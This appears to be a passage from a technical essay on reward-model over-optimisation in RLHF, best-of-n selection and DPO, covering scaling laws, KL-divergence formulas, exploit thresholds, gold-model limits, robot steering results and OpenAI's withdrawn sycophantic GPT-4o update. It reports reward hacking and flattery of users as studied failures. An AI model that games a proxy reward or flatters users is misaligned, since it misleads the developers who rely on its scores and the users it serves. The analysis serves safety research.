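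Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the new results followed the curve. The test covered a smaller range than the number of draws suggests, since sixty times as many draws increases d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they showed that a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the later part, but they had already seen the later parts when they chose the formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, even though it looks close to a straight line when plotted against d.

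### The divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from the standard formula instead of estimating it from samples. The formula has a short derivation. Rank every possible answer by proxy reward and let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given one. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has u below some value only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio between the new probability and the old one, and the divergence is the average of its logarithm:

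KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. For n = 100, the result is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats.

The formula overstates the divergence when draws can tie, as in the rice question. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is an upper limit. Their example is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most give the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

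The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. For n = 100, the formula is accurate if every answer's probability is far below 1 in 20,000. Long answers usually meet this condition easily, but one-word answers don't. The error matters most when the highest-scoring answer is fairly common, because the search then runs out of better answers.

The divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − ln n for the divergence of the reference model from best-of-n. For n = 100 this is 94 nats, compared with 3.6 nats in the usual direction. The difference is so large because best-of-100 almost never gives the low-scoring answers that the reference model often gives. The usual figure can therefore understate how much best-of-100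 changes the model's output.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave a higher peak gold reward. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for different sizes. For reinforcement learning they could hold α_RL constant across sizes, which means a larger proxy delayed the fall in gold reward without speeding up the initial rise. They attribute most of the β term to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, so the fall in β with proxy size suggests that larger proxies score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

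More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training repeatedly on the same data helped little. On average, a proxy trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a test penalty of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Training four times on those comparisons lowered the penalty only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same test penalty would hold up equally well under search, whatever their sizes, but they found only weak evidence for this.

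The size of the language model had little effect on over-optimisation, although a more capable model might be expected to find a proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues compared their usual model with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They compared only two models, both very small by current standards, so the result is not strong evidence about modern ones.

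Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty mattered less than its popularity suggests. They trained with penalties of several strengths, and the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A penalised run followed the same curve as an unpenalised one but stopped sooner, so ending the unpenalised run early would have worked as well. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, nevertheless calls the penalty the main tool in practice. The two views are compatible, because a penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful when the gold reward cannot be measured, though the developer has to decide where to stop.

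Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, about ten times as much in the published graphs by Lambert's estimate. Both its gains and its losses came at a higher divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing methods by KL divergence. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Finding that best-of-n peaks at 5 nats, for example, is a poor guide to when to stop reinforcement learning.

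The reinforcement learning formula also suggests what a developer would gain from collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy during the run. Suppose the developer divides a run of length d into k equal stages, each with a fresh proxy. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k) × (α_RL − β_RL × ln(d/k)), and the total is:

gold reward = d × (α_RL − β_RL × ln d + β_RL × ln k)

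Retraining therefore adds β_RL × d × ln k. It helps most with proxies whose curves bend downwards strongly, and going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. The formula is extrapolated from runs with a single proxy, and it must fail for very short stages, where it would predict unlimited gains.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes the formula for the tilted distribution and solves it for the reward:

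reward = β × ln(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. Training then adjusts the language model so that its probabilities predict people's choices. Because there is no separate proxy to exploit, one might hope that DPO would avoid over-optimisation.

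Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. As β fell and the models moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then dropped. With small values of β, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse with further training. IPO was the least affected.

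The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The experiments therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't establish the exact form of the curve.

The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest did so much less. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models over-optimise less, but that the size of the language model hardly matters. The DPO result is consistent with both findings, because in DPO the language model also serves as the reward model. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not stop the fall.

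Preference comparisons do not determine how much probability a model should give to answers outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. If the reference model gives these two equal probability, any model that does the same minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives them one chance in a million each and almost always produces the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many such solutions exist. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison and found that all three methods moved probability onto answers that were not in the data.

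For DPO and SLiC, how well a model predicted people's choices had almost no relationship to its win rate, so the usual training statistics would not have revealed over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists DPO, along with RLHF and selection at the time of use, as settings where over-optimisation persists.

### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats. The smaller of ln M and K therefore limits the gain.

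Their model has a fixed set of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The reference model chooses answers independently of their rewards, so its answers are average. The developer sees M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and uses them to pick better answers.

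The first limit comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Take f to be t times the amount by which an answer's true reward exceeds the average, where t is any positive number. The reference model's true rewards are normally distributed, so the average of exp(f) is exp(t²σ²/2), and the inequality becomes:

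t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With a budget of 2 nats, for example, no method can gain more than two standard deviations, however good its reward model.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, so picking one of those gives an average reward. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew their true rewards exactly could only take the best of them, and the best of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 ln N). Allowing for prompts with no relevant answer among them, the limit is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so:

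gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4 and the gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations. Best-of-n reaches 6.4 nats at about 1,600 draws, and beyond that only more data can raise this limit on the gain. With 30,000 comparisons, the limit is 2.9 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly attainable by choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which ranks them completely. Picking the highest-ranked relevant answer then gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. The same holds if the labels have Bradley–Terry noise, because each answer is compared with many others and the noise averages out.

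For best-of-n, the law implies that n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, M, because the divergence is about ln n − 1 and the useful budget grows as ln M. The theory explains where the gains stop, but not why the gold reward falls afterwards. Its proxy, unlike real ones, is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so searching harder against it does no harm on average.

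Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated 600 answers to each, enough for 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each, they found the n that gave the highest average gold reward for each proxy. They also reweighted the same answers according to the tilted distribution and got similar results. For four of the ten settings, the table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each formula explains (1 is a perfect fit).

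| Proxy, labels and method | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, tilted distribution | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √ln M over ln M is much weaker. √ln M fits slightly better in most settings, and the difference is statistically significant for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but ln M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two formulas are hard to distinguish because each fit used only ten proxies and because a graph of √ln M against ln M is almost straight between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, deviating from a straight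 line by at most about 4% of its total rise. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, since both formulas imply that each doubling of the data brings a small and similar improvement.

The fit doesn't prove the theory, for two reasons. First, the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, but every answer in the test was new, so all of the measured gain came from generalisation. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this. Second, proxies with more data also had more training. They updated their weights once per 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data had one update and the proxy with the most had 500. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same data don't help, which suggests that the amount of training matters less than it might, but a direct test would be better.

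### What a gold model can stand in for

A gold model can label any number of answers consistently and at little cost. This makes it useful for comparing proxies, search methods and amounts of data under identical conditions, and for finding the general shape of the curve. It is much less useful for predicting when a real system will start to get worse.

The gold model has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues publish the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws it chose "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 draws it chose a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 draws it chose an answer about potholes that damage passing cars, which scored 0.55. The gold model therefore scored a wrong answer above the correct one. Averaging over many questions smooths out some of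 this variation, but it does not remove errors that the gold model makes consistently.

These errors probably get worse as the search becomes more extreme. Like any reward model, the gold model was trained on a limited range of answers, and an extreme search is designed to find unusual ones. The gold score is therefore least reliable at the right-hand end of each curve, where over-optimisation is most severe.

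The gold model and the proxies may also make the same mistakes. In the original experiments they shared an architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. If both overrate long answers, a search that produces padding will raise both scores. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Such correlation would make real over-optimisation worse than measured. The opposite error is also possible, because the gold model may have quirks that people don't care about, and a proxy that lacks them will look worse than it is.

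Gold labels are also cleaner than human ones. InstructGPT's labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, so a proxy would probably learn less from 100,000 human comparisons than from the same number of gold-model comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones, are more realistic. But their noise is random, whereas people also make systematic mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone.

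Lambert describes an alternative from Anthropic that uses real human comparisons. The researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a language model against one of them and scored its outputs with both. When the two scores diverge, the language model must be exploiting something peculiar to the first reward model. The method misses errors that both reward models learned from the same group of people, so it gives a lower bound on over-optimisation.

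### Evidence without a gold model

In some tasks, researchers can check the true reward directly. An informal experiment used MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. A weak language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a classifier trained to recognise correct reasoning picked the best of n. As n grew, the share of correct answers often went up and then down.

A second version of the test used a deliberately misaligned classifier, which combined the original score with a small penalty for solutions that a stronger model judged correct. It therefore favoured the worse of two solutions with nearly equal scores. Even a slight penalty greatly reduced the share of correct answers before the original classifier's score for the chosen solutions fell noticeably, so monitoring only that score would have missed the problem. Nobody trained a reward model to behave this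 way, so the test shows how much damage such a model could do but gives no reason to expect one.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in simulated robots. A control model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, and a physics simulator predicted the results and scored them for safety and progress. The researchers gave this simulator, which was not a learned reward model, deliberate errors, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres or making the arm respond too strongly. They then scored the chosen movements again with an accurate simulator.

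In some tasks, results got worse with more candidates. With an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, the share of episodes completed safely in one group of human-safety tasks fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. When the task was to move a frying pan, the predicted reward rose from 0.12 to 0.20, while the accurate reward stayed close to zero and fell slightly.

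Khattar and colleagues chose these examples because they show the effect strongly, and the samples are small. In the soda task, successes fell from five in ten to one in ten, and the fall from 82% to 70% is a difference of six episodes out of 50. Across all 60 tasks and all three types of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an accurate simulator. On average, the errors reduced the benefit of searching without reversing it. Violations fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with the accurate simulator but only to 9.1% with the faulty ones, so most of the lost benefit was in safety.

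The best-known case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides complimenting users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning raised whichever reward was easiest to increase.

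The user trial and OpenAI's automated evaluations both looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the expert testers' doubts. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

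This failure in training and testing can't be treated as a measurement of over-optimisation, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no curve of reward against quality. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed or whether a shorter run would have avoided the problem. However, users did like the answers at first, so the case involves the gap between approval and true reward, which gold-model experiments leave out.

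## What the reward temperature controls

The optimum of the penalised objective in RLHF has a simple formula, so we can calculate how changing β affects the outputs without training anything.

### The best distribution for a given β

Let q be any distribution over answers, ref the reference model and r the proxy reward. The penalised objective is:

J(q) = Σ q(y) × r(y) − β × Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / ref(y))

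Since r(y) is the same as β × ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the two sums combine into one:

J(q) = −β × Σ q(y) × ln( q(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

The values ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives the tilted distribution, tilted(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective becomes:

J(q) = β × ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ tilted)

β × ln Z does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if q and the tilted distribution are identical, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it also underlies variational inference, a standard way of approximating distributions that are hard to compute. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* points out that if a developer sets a KL budget instead of a KL penalty, the best distribution within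 the budget is also a tilted one. β is then just small enough to use up the budget.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

tilted(A) / tilted(B) = ref(A) / ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Reward scores affect the relative probability of two outputs only through the difference between the scores divided by β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value such as β = 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the scores are spread. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to explain how exploitation arises. If two images are equally likely at first and the reward model scores the worse one higher, that image becomes more likely than the better one.

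### Prior and evidence

The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On the rice question, the reference model's odds of "No" against "Yes" are 1 to 9. With β = 1, the 2-point advantage of "No" multiplies those odds by e², or 7.4. The new odds are 7.4 to 9, which gives "No" a probability of 45%.

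In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, so exp(r) is that probability. With β = 1, a text with a 50% chance of being inoffensive keeps half its weight before rescaling, and the tilted distribution is exactly the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

A Bradley–Terry reward model also gives β = 1 a natural meaning. The exponential of the score difference between two answers is the predicted odds that a person prefers the first to the second, so the tilt multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds once. A smaller β raises the preference odds to a higher power. Because exp(r/0.5) is the square of exp(r), β = 0.5 has the same effect as two independent judges giving the same verdict, and β = 0.1 has the same effect as ten. But there is only one reward model, and if its score is wrong, repeating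 it adds no information.

Typical values of β are much smaller than 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried values between 0.00001 and 0.1 in their training runs. In the formula, β = 0.05 multiplies each score by 20, so a 2-point advantage multiplies the odds by e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷. Training usually stops well short of such an extreme target, so with a β this small, the length and settings of the run probably matter more than the formula.

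As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every answer and the tilted distribution approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer that the reference model can produce. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as Bayesian updating, where a weak penalty (small β) means taking the evidence as "absolute truth" and a strong penalty means making only a modest update. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also allows a negative tilt, which favours low scores, in case a reward model is so misaligned that its lower-scoring answers tend to be better.

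The greedy limit is a problem even with a perfect reward model. Korbak and colleagues point out that, without a penalty, the best model always outputs its single top-scoring text, because the average reward doesn't measure variety.

Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian reading to separate two kinds of failure. Developers can aim for the wrong distribution, because the reward model is faulty or β is badly chosen, or they can fail to reach the distribution they aimed for. Better training or sampling fixes only the second kind. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reading currently offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β. The exponential weighting is also a convention, and other rules are possible. To enforce an absolute rule, such as a ban on swearing, one could give zero weight to every text that breaks it and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

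### The three-class example

For the three-class example, the unscaled weights are 0.8999 for ordinary answers, 0.1 × exp(2/β) for good answers and 0.0001 × exp(6/β) for exploits. Dividing by their sum gives the following:

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 23.2% | 0.2% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 53.6% | 44.0% | 2.4% | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
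| 0.87 | 45.1% | 49.9% | 5.0% | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 71.9% | 6.47 | 4.80 | −1.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 9.21 | 6.00 | −3.00 |

True reward starts at 0.20 in the reference model, peaks at 0.85 when β is about 0.87, and falls to zero when β is about 0.615. Useful and harmful settings are therefore close together. Someone who found β = 1 helpful and halved it would move from the second row of the table to the fourth.

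The peak is low because the tilt promotes exploits faster than good answers. An exploit scores three times as far above an ordinary answer as a good answer does, so the tilt multiplies its odds against an ordinary answer by exp(6/β), the cube of the exp(2/β) for a good answer. When a lower β doubles the odds of a good answer, it multiplies the odds of an exploit by eight. Best-of-n reached a true reward of 1.97 on the same example because it uses only the ranking of the scores, not how far apart they are.

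### When an exploit takes over

Suppose that an exploit has reference probability p and scores Δ points above a typical answer. Typical answers together have a reference probability close to 1, so the exploit outweighs them once p × exp(Δ/β) is greater than 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

β < Δ / ln(1/p)

If the reference model gives the exploit with probability p, a model that always gave it would have a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the reference model. At β per nat, the penalty would be β × ln(1/p). The exploit becomes the trained model's main response once its extra reward reaches that amount.

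In the three-class example, Δ is 6 and ln(1/p) is 9.21, so the threshold is 0.65. The same reasoning applies to any pair of classes. Exploits score 4 points more than good answers and are a thousand times rarer, so they become more common than good answers when the reward temperature falls below 4 / ln(1,000), or 0.58. Below about 0.56, they make up more than half of the output.

Rarity gives little protection because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the exploit's probability. If the exploit were a million times rarer, with a probability of one in ten billion, the threshold would fall only from 0.65 to 0.26. Doubling the exploit's advantage from 6 points to 12 would double the threshold from 0.65 to 1.3. A very rare answer with a greatly inflated score can therefore be more dangerous than a fairly common answer with a slightly inflated one.

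The condition is also a late warning, because the average true reward peaks at β = 0.87, when exploits make up only 5% of answers, and has been falling for a while by the time exploits outweigh ordinary answers. A developer who has not yet seen an exploit also doesn't know its probability or its score, so the formula is more useful for understanding a failure than for predicting one.

### One setting for merit and error

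Temperature scales the reward model's correct judgements and its mistakes by the same factor. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, then

exp(proxy reward / β) = exp(true reward / β) × exp(error / β)

and no choice of β strengthens one factor without strengthening the other. Two answers with equal proxy rewards keep their reference odds at every β, even if one deserves its score and the other is an exploit.

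Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, gave a small transformer 64 multiplication problems and a checker that accepted, for each problem, the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is the same as before training, for any β. They use this result as a baseline for studying real training.

Before gradient training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced the share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. A larger learning rate raised this share by 60 percentage points.

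The problems all use the same weights, so when the checker accepts or rejects a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more or less likely on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own weights, the share no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. The model was tiny and the checker was a program, not a learned reward model, but the result shows that training can favour or suppress exploits in ways that β does not control.

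Some errors arise because reward models learn from comparisons. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe training data that compares answers using a search tool only with each other, and answers written from memory only with each other. Adding one point to the reward of every answer that uses the tool changes none of the model's predictions for these comparisons, so the data cannot rule it out. But the tilt depends on the difference in reward between the two groups, so with β = 0.25 that arbitrary point multiplies the odds of using the tool by e⁴, or about 55.

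Lowering the tilt slows the movement of probability into misjudged cases without changing its direction. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the rate of this movement equals the covariance, under the current tilted distribution, between being a misjudged case and having a high score. Stopping or reversing the movement requires some information about where the errors are.

One source of such information is the reward model's uncertainty about each answer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each score with a pessimistic one, chosen by a hypothetical adversary who can lower the reward but is penalised for departing from the reward model's distribution over it. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the pessimistic score is μ − s²/(2β), where β sets the strength of this penalty and need not equal the β in the policy's KL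 penalty.

Suppose the pessimistic score is the reward model's mean estimate minus half the variance. An exploit with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4 scores −2. A good answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores about 1.9, so it ranks above the exploit. Unlike a change of temperature, this penalty for uncertainty can reverse a ranking. It fails if the exploit has a high mean and a small standard deviation.

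### Predicting the change in true reward

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for what tilting does to true reward. Define an answer's tilting weight, w, as its new probability divided by its old one, which is exp(r/β)/Z. The average true reward after tilting is the average of w × true reward over the reference model's answers. The weights themselves average 1, so subtracting the original average gives a covariance:

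change in true reward = average(w × true reward) − average(w) × average(true reward) = Cov(true reward, w)

In the three-class example with β = 1, the weights are 0.60 for ordinary answers, 4.40 for good answers and 240 for exploits. Good answers contribute 0.1 × 4.40 × 2 = 0.88 to the new average and exploits subtract 0.0001 × 240 × 3 = 0.07, so the average rises by 0.61 from its original value of 0.20. With β = 0.5, the weight of an exploit rises to about 7,190. Exploits then subtract 2.16 and good answers add only 0.48, so the average falls by 1.87 from its original value.

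The formula shows how a reward model can have a 0.99 correlation with true reward, as in this example, and still do harm. An ordinary correlation weights every sampled answer equally, but the effect of tilting depends on the exponential of the score, which a few extreme answers can dominate.

As 1/β increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward under the current tilted distribution. It peaks when that covariance reaches zero, where the tilted model's answers with higher proxy reward no longer tend to have higher true reward.

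Because the formula uses only the reference model's answers, a developer could in principle predict the result of alignment before aligning the model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their estimates of the reward gain usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly for small β. However, an estimate can settle on a wrong value. In the three-class example, 90% of samples of 1,000 answers contain no exploit. With β = 0.5, the prediction from such a sample is an average true reward of about 1.72, when the correct value is −1.67. The developer would also need a gold model or a reliable check to supply true rewards for the sampled answers.

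#### The gap to ideal alignment

To measure the harm done by a faulty reward model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare two tilted distributions with the same β, one using the true reward and the other using the proxy. The gap is the difference between their average true rewards. For bounded rewards, they prove that:

gap ≤ (W / β) × (standard deviation of true reward) × (root-mean-square error)

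W is the largest tilting weight that arises as the reward changes gradually from the true one to the proxy. The bound grows with the error and grows quickly as β falls, because 1/β and W both increase. The gap in the three-class example also grows as β falls: it is 0.01 at β = 2, 0.09 at β = 1, 3.39 at β = 0.5 and 4.99 at β = 0.25.

The bound is much too loose to predict the size of the gap. In this example, the bound at β = 1 is about 13, but the gap is 0.09 and cannot exceed 5, the difference between the best and worst true rewards.

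If the errors are independent of true reward and the normalising constant Z is finite, the gap is zero at every β, however large the errors. The factor exp(error/β) changes the distribution of errors under the tilted model, but the distribution of true rewards is exactly what it would be with a perfect reward model. Heavy-tailed errors can make Z infinite, and then no tilted distribution exists.

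Even when a reward model's errors are independent of the true reward, reaching a given true reward takes more KL divergence than it would with a perfect reward model. If the true rewards and the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, it takes twice as many nats. At a fixed KL divergence, the gain in true reward is 71% of the gain with a perfect reward model.

### Two laws for the reward gain

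Researchers have two formulas for how much proxy reward a given amount of KL divergence can buy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the optimum satisfies:

gain in proxy reward = β × (KL(tilted ‖ ref) + KL(ref ‖ tilted))

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The law follows from the rearrangement that DPO uses, r = β × ln(tilted/ref) + β × ln Z. The average of r over the tilted distribution is β × KL(tilted ‖ ref) + β × ln Z, and its average over the reference model is −β × KL(ref ‖ tilted) + β × ln Z. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the ln Z terms. In the three-class example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.51 and 0.32 nats, and the proxy reward rises by their sum, from 0.20 to 1.02.

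The older formula is the same σ√(2 × KL) limit as in Aouad and colleagues' theory, but here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* proves this limit for all sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution. If the rewards are not normally distributed, σ may have to be larger than their standard deviation.

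Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their law as disproving the √KL one. But when rewards are normally distributed, the two are the same. Multiplying a normal density with mean μ and variance σ² by exp(r/β) adds r/β to its exponent, and completing the square gives:

−(r − μ)² / (2σ²) + r/β = −(r − μ − σ²/β)² / (2σ²) + constant

The result is another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean that is σ²/β higher. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variances is the squared difference in means divided by 2σ², so here it is σ²/(2β²) in both directions. The Jeffreys law gives a gain of β × σ²/β² = σ²/β. The √KL law gives σ × √(σ²/β²), which is also σ²/β, so the tilted distribution reaches the older bound exactly.

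The laws also agree approximately for other reward distributions when the tilt is weak, since both divergences are then close to σ²/(2β²). They differ when β is small enough for unusual answers to dominate. In the three-class example, σ is 0.60, and at β = 0.5 the divergence is 6.47 nats. The √KL formula gives a gain of 2.2, but the actual gain in proxy reward is 4.6. A gain far above the formula's value is a sign that some answers score much higher than expected under a normal distribution, but it doesn't show whether those scores are accurate.

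Korbak and colleagues left open why proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL during training in earlier RLHF experiments, which the Bayesian reading did not seem to explain. With normally distributed rewards, the optima for successively smaller values of β follow exactly this relationship. This is at most part of the explanation, because a training run doesn't pass through a series of optima, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured gains well below the optimum for reinforcement learning.

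### The temperature that matches best-of-n

Best-of-n has no temperature, but for normally distributed rewards it is possible to find a β that selects about as strongly. The best of n draws scores about μ + σ√(2 ln n), while the tilted distribution has an average score of μ + σ²/β. Setting these equal gives:

β ≈ σ / √(2 ln n)

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, derive this relationship with a correction, because √(2 ln n) overstates the typical maximum, especially for small n. Their version replaces √(2 ln n) with √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)), which approximates the most likely value of the maximum. One could instead match the average reward or the KL divergence, and the answers differ somewhat:

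| Method of matching | n = 16 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rough formula | β = 0.42σ | β = 0.27σ |
| Faria and Smith's correction | β = 0.62σ | β = 0.32σ |
| Equal average proxy reward | β = 0.57σ | β = 0.31σ |
| Equal KL divergence | β = 0.52σ | β = 0.29σ |

The choice of method hardly matters for n = 1,024, but for n = 16 the rough formula gives a noticeably greedier temperature than the other methods. Under all of them, best-of-n becomes greedy slowly as n grows. In the rough formula, halving β requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 16 to 65,536. Reaching β = 0.1σ would take e⁵⁰ draws, or about 5 × 10²¹.

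The conversion depends on σ, which varies from prompt to prompt. A fixed n selects the same top fraction of answers on every prompt, whatever its σ, but a fixed β selects more strongly on prompts where the scores are more widely spread.

Faria and Smith assume that each answer has a distinct score and that the scores for a prompt follow a mixture of two normal distributions, which they report seeing in their own data. One component dominates among the highest scores, so σ is its standard deviation and n counts only the draws from it. They match only the peak of the reward distribution. The spreads differ because the tilted rewards keep a standard deviation of σ, while the maximum of n draws varies less as n grows. For n = 1,024, the maximum has a standard deviation of about a third of σ.

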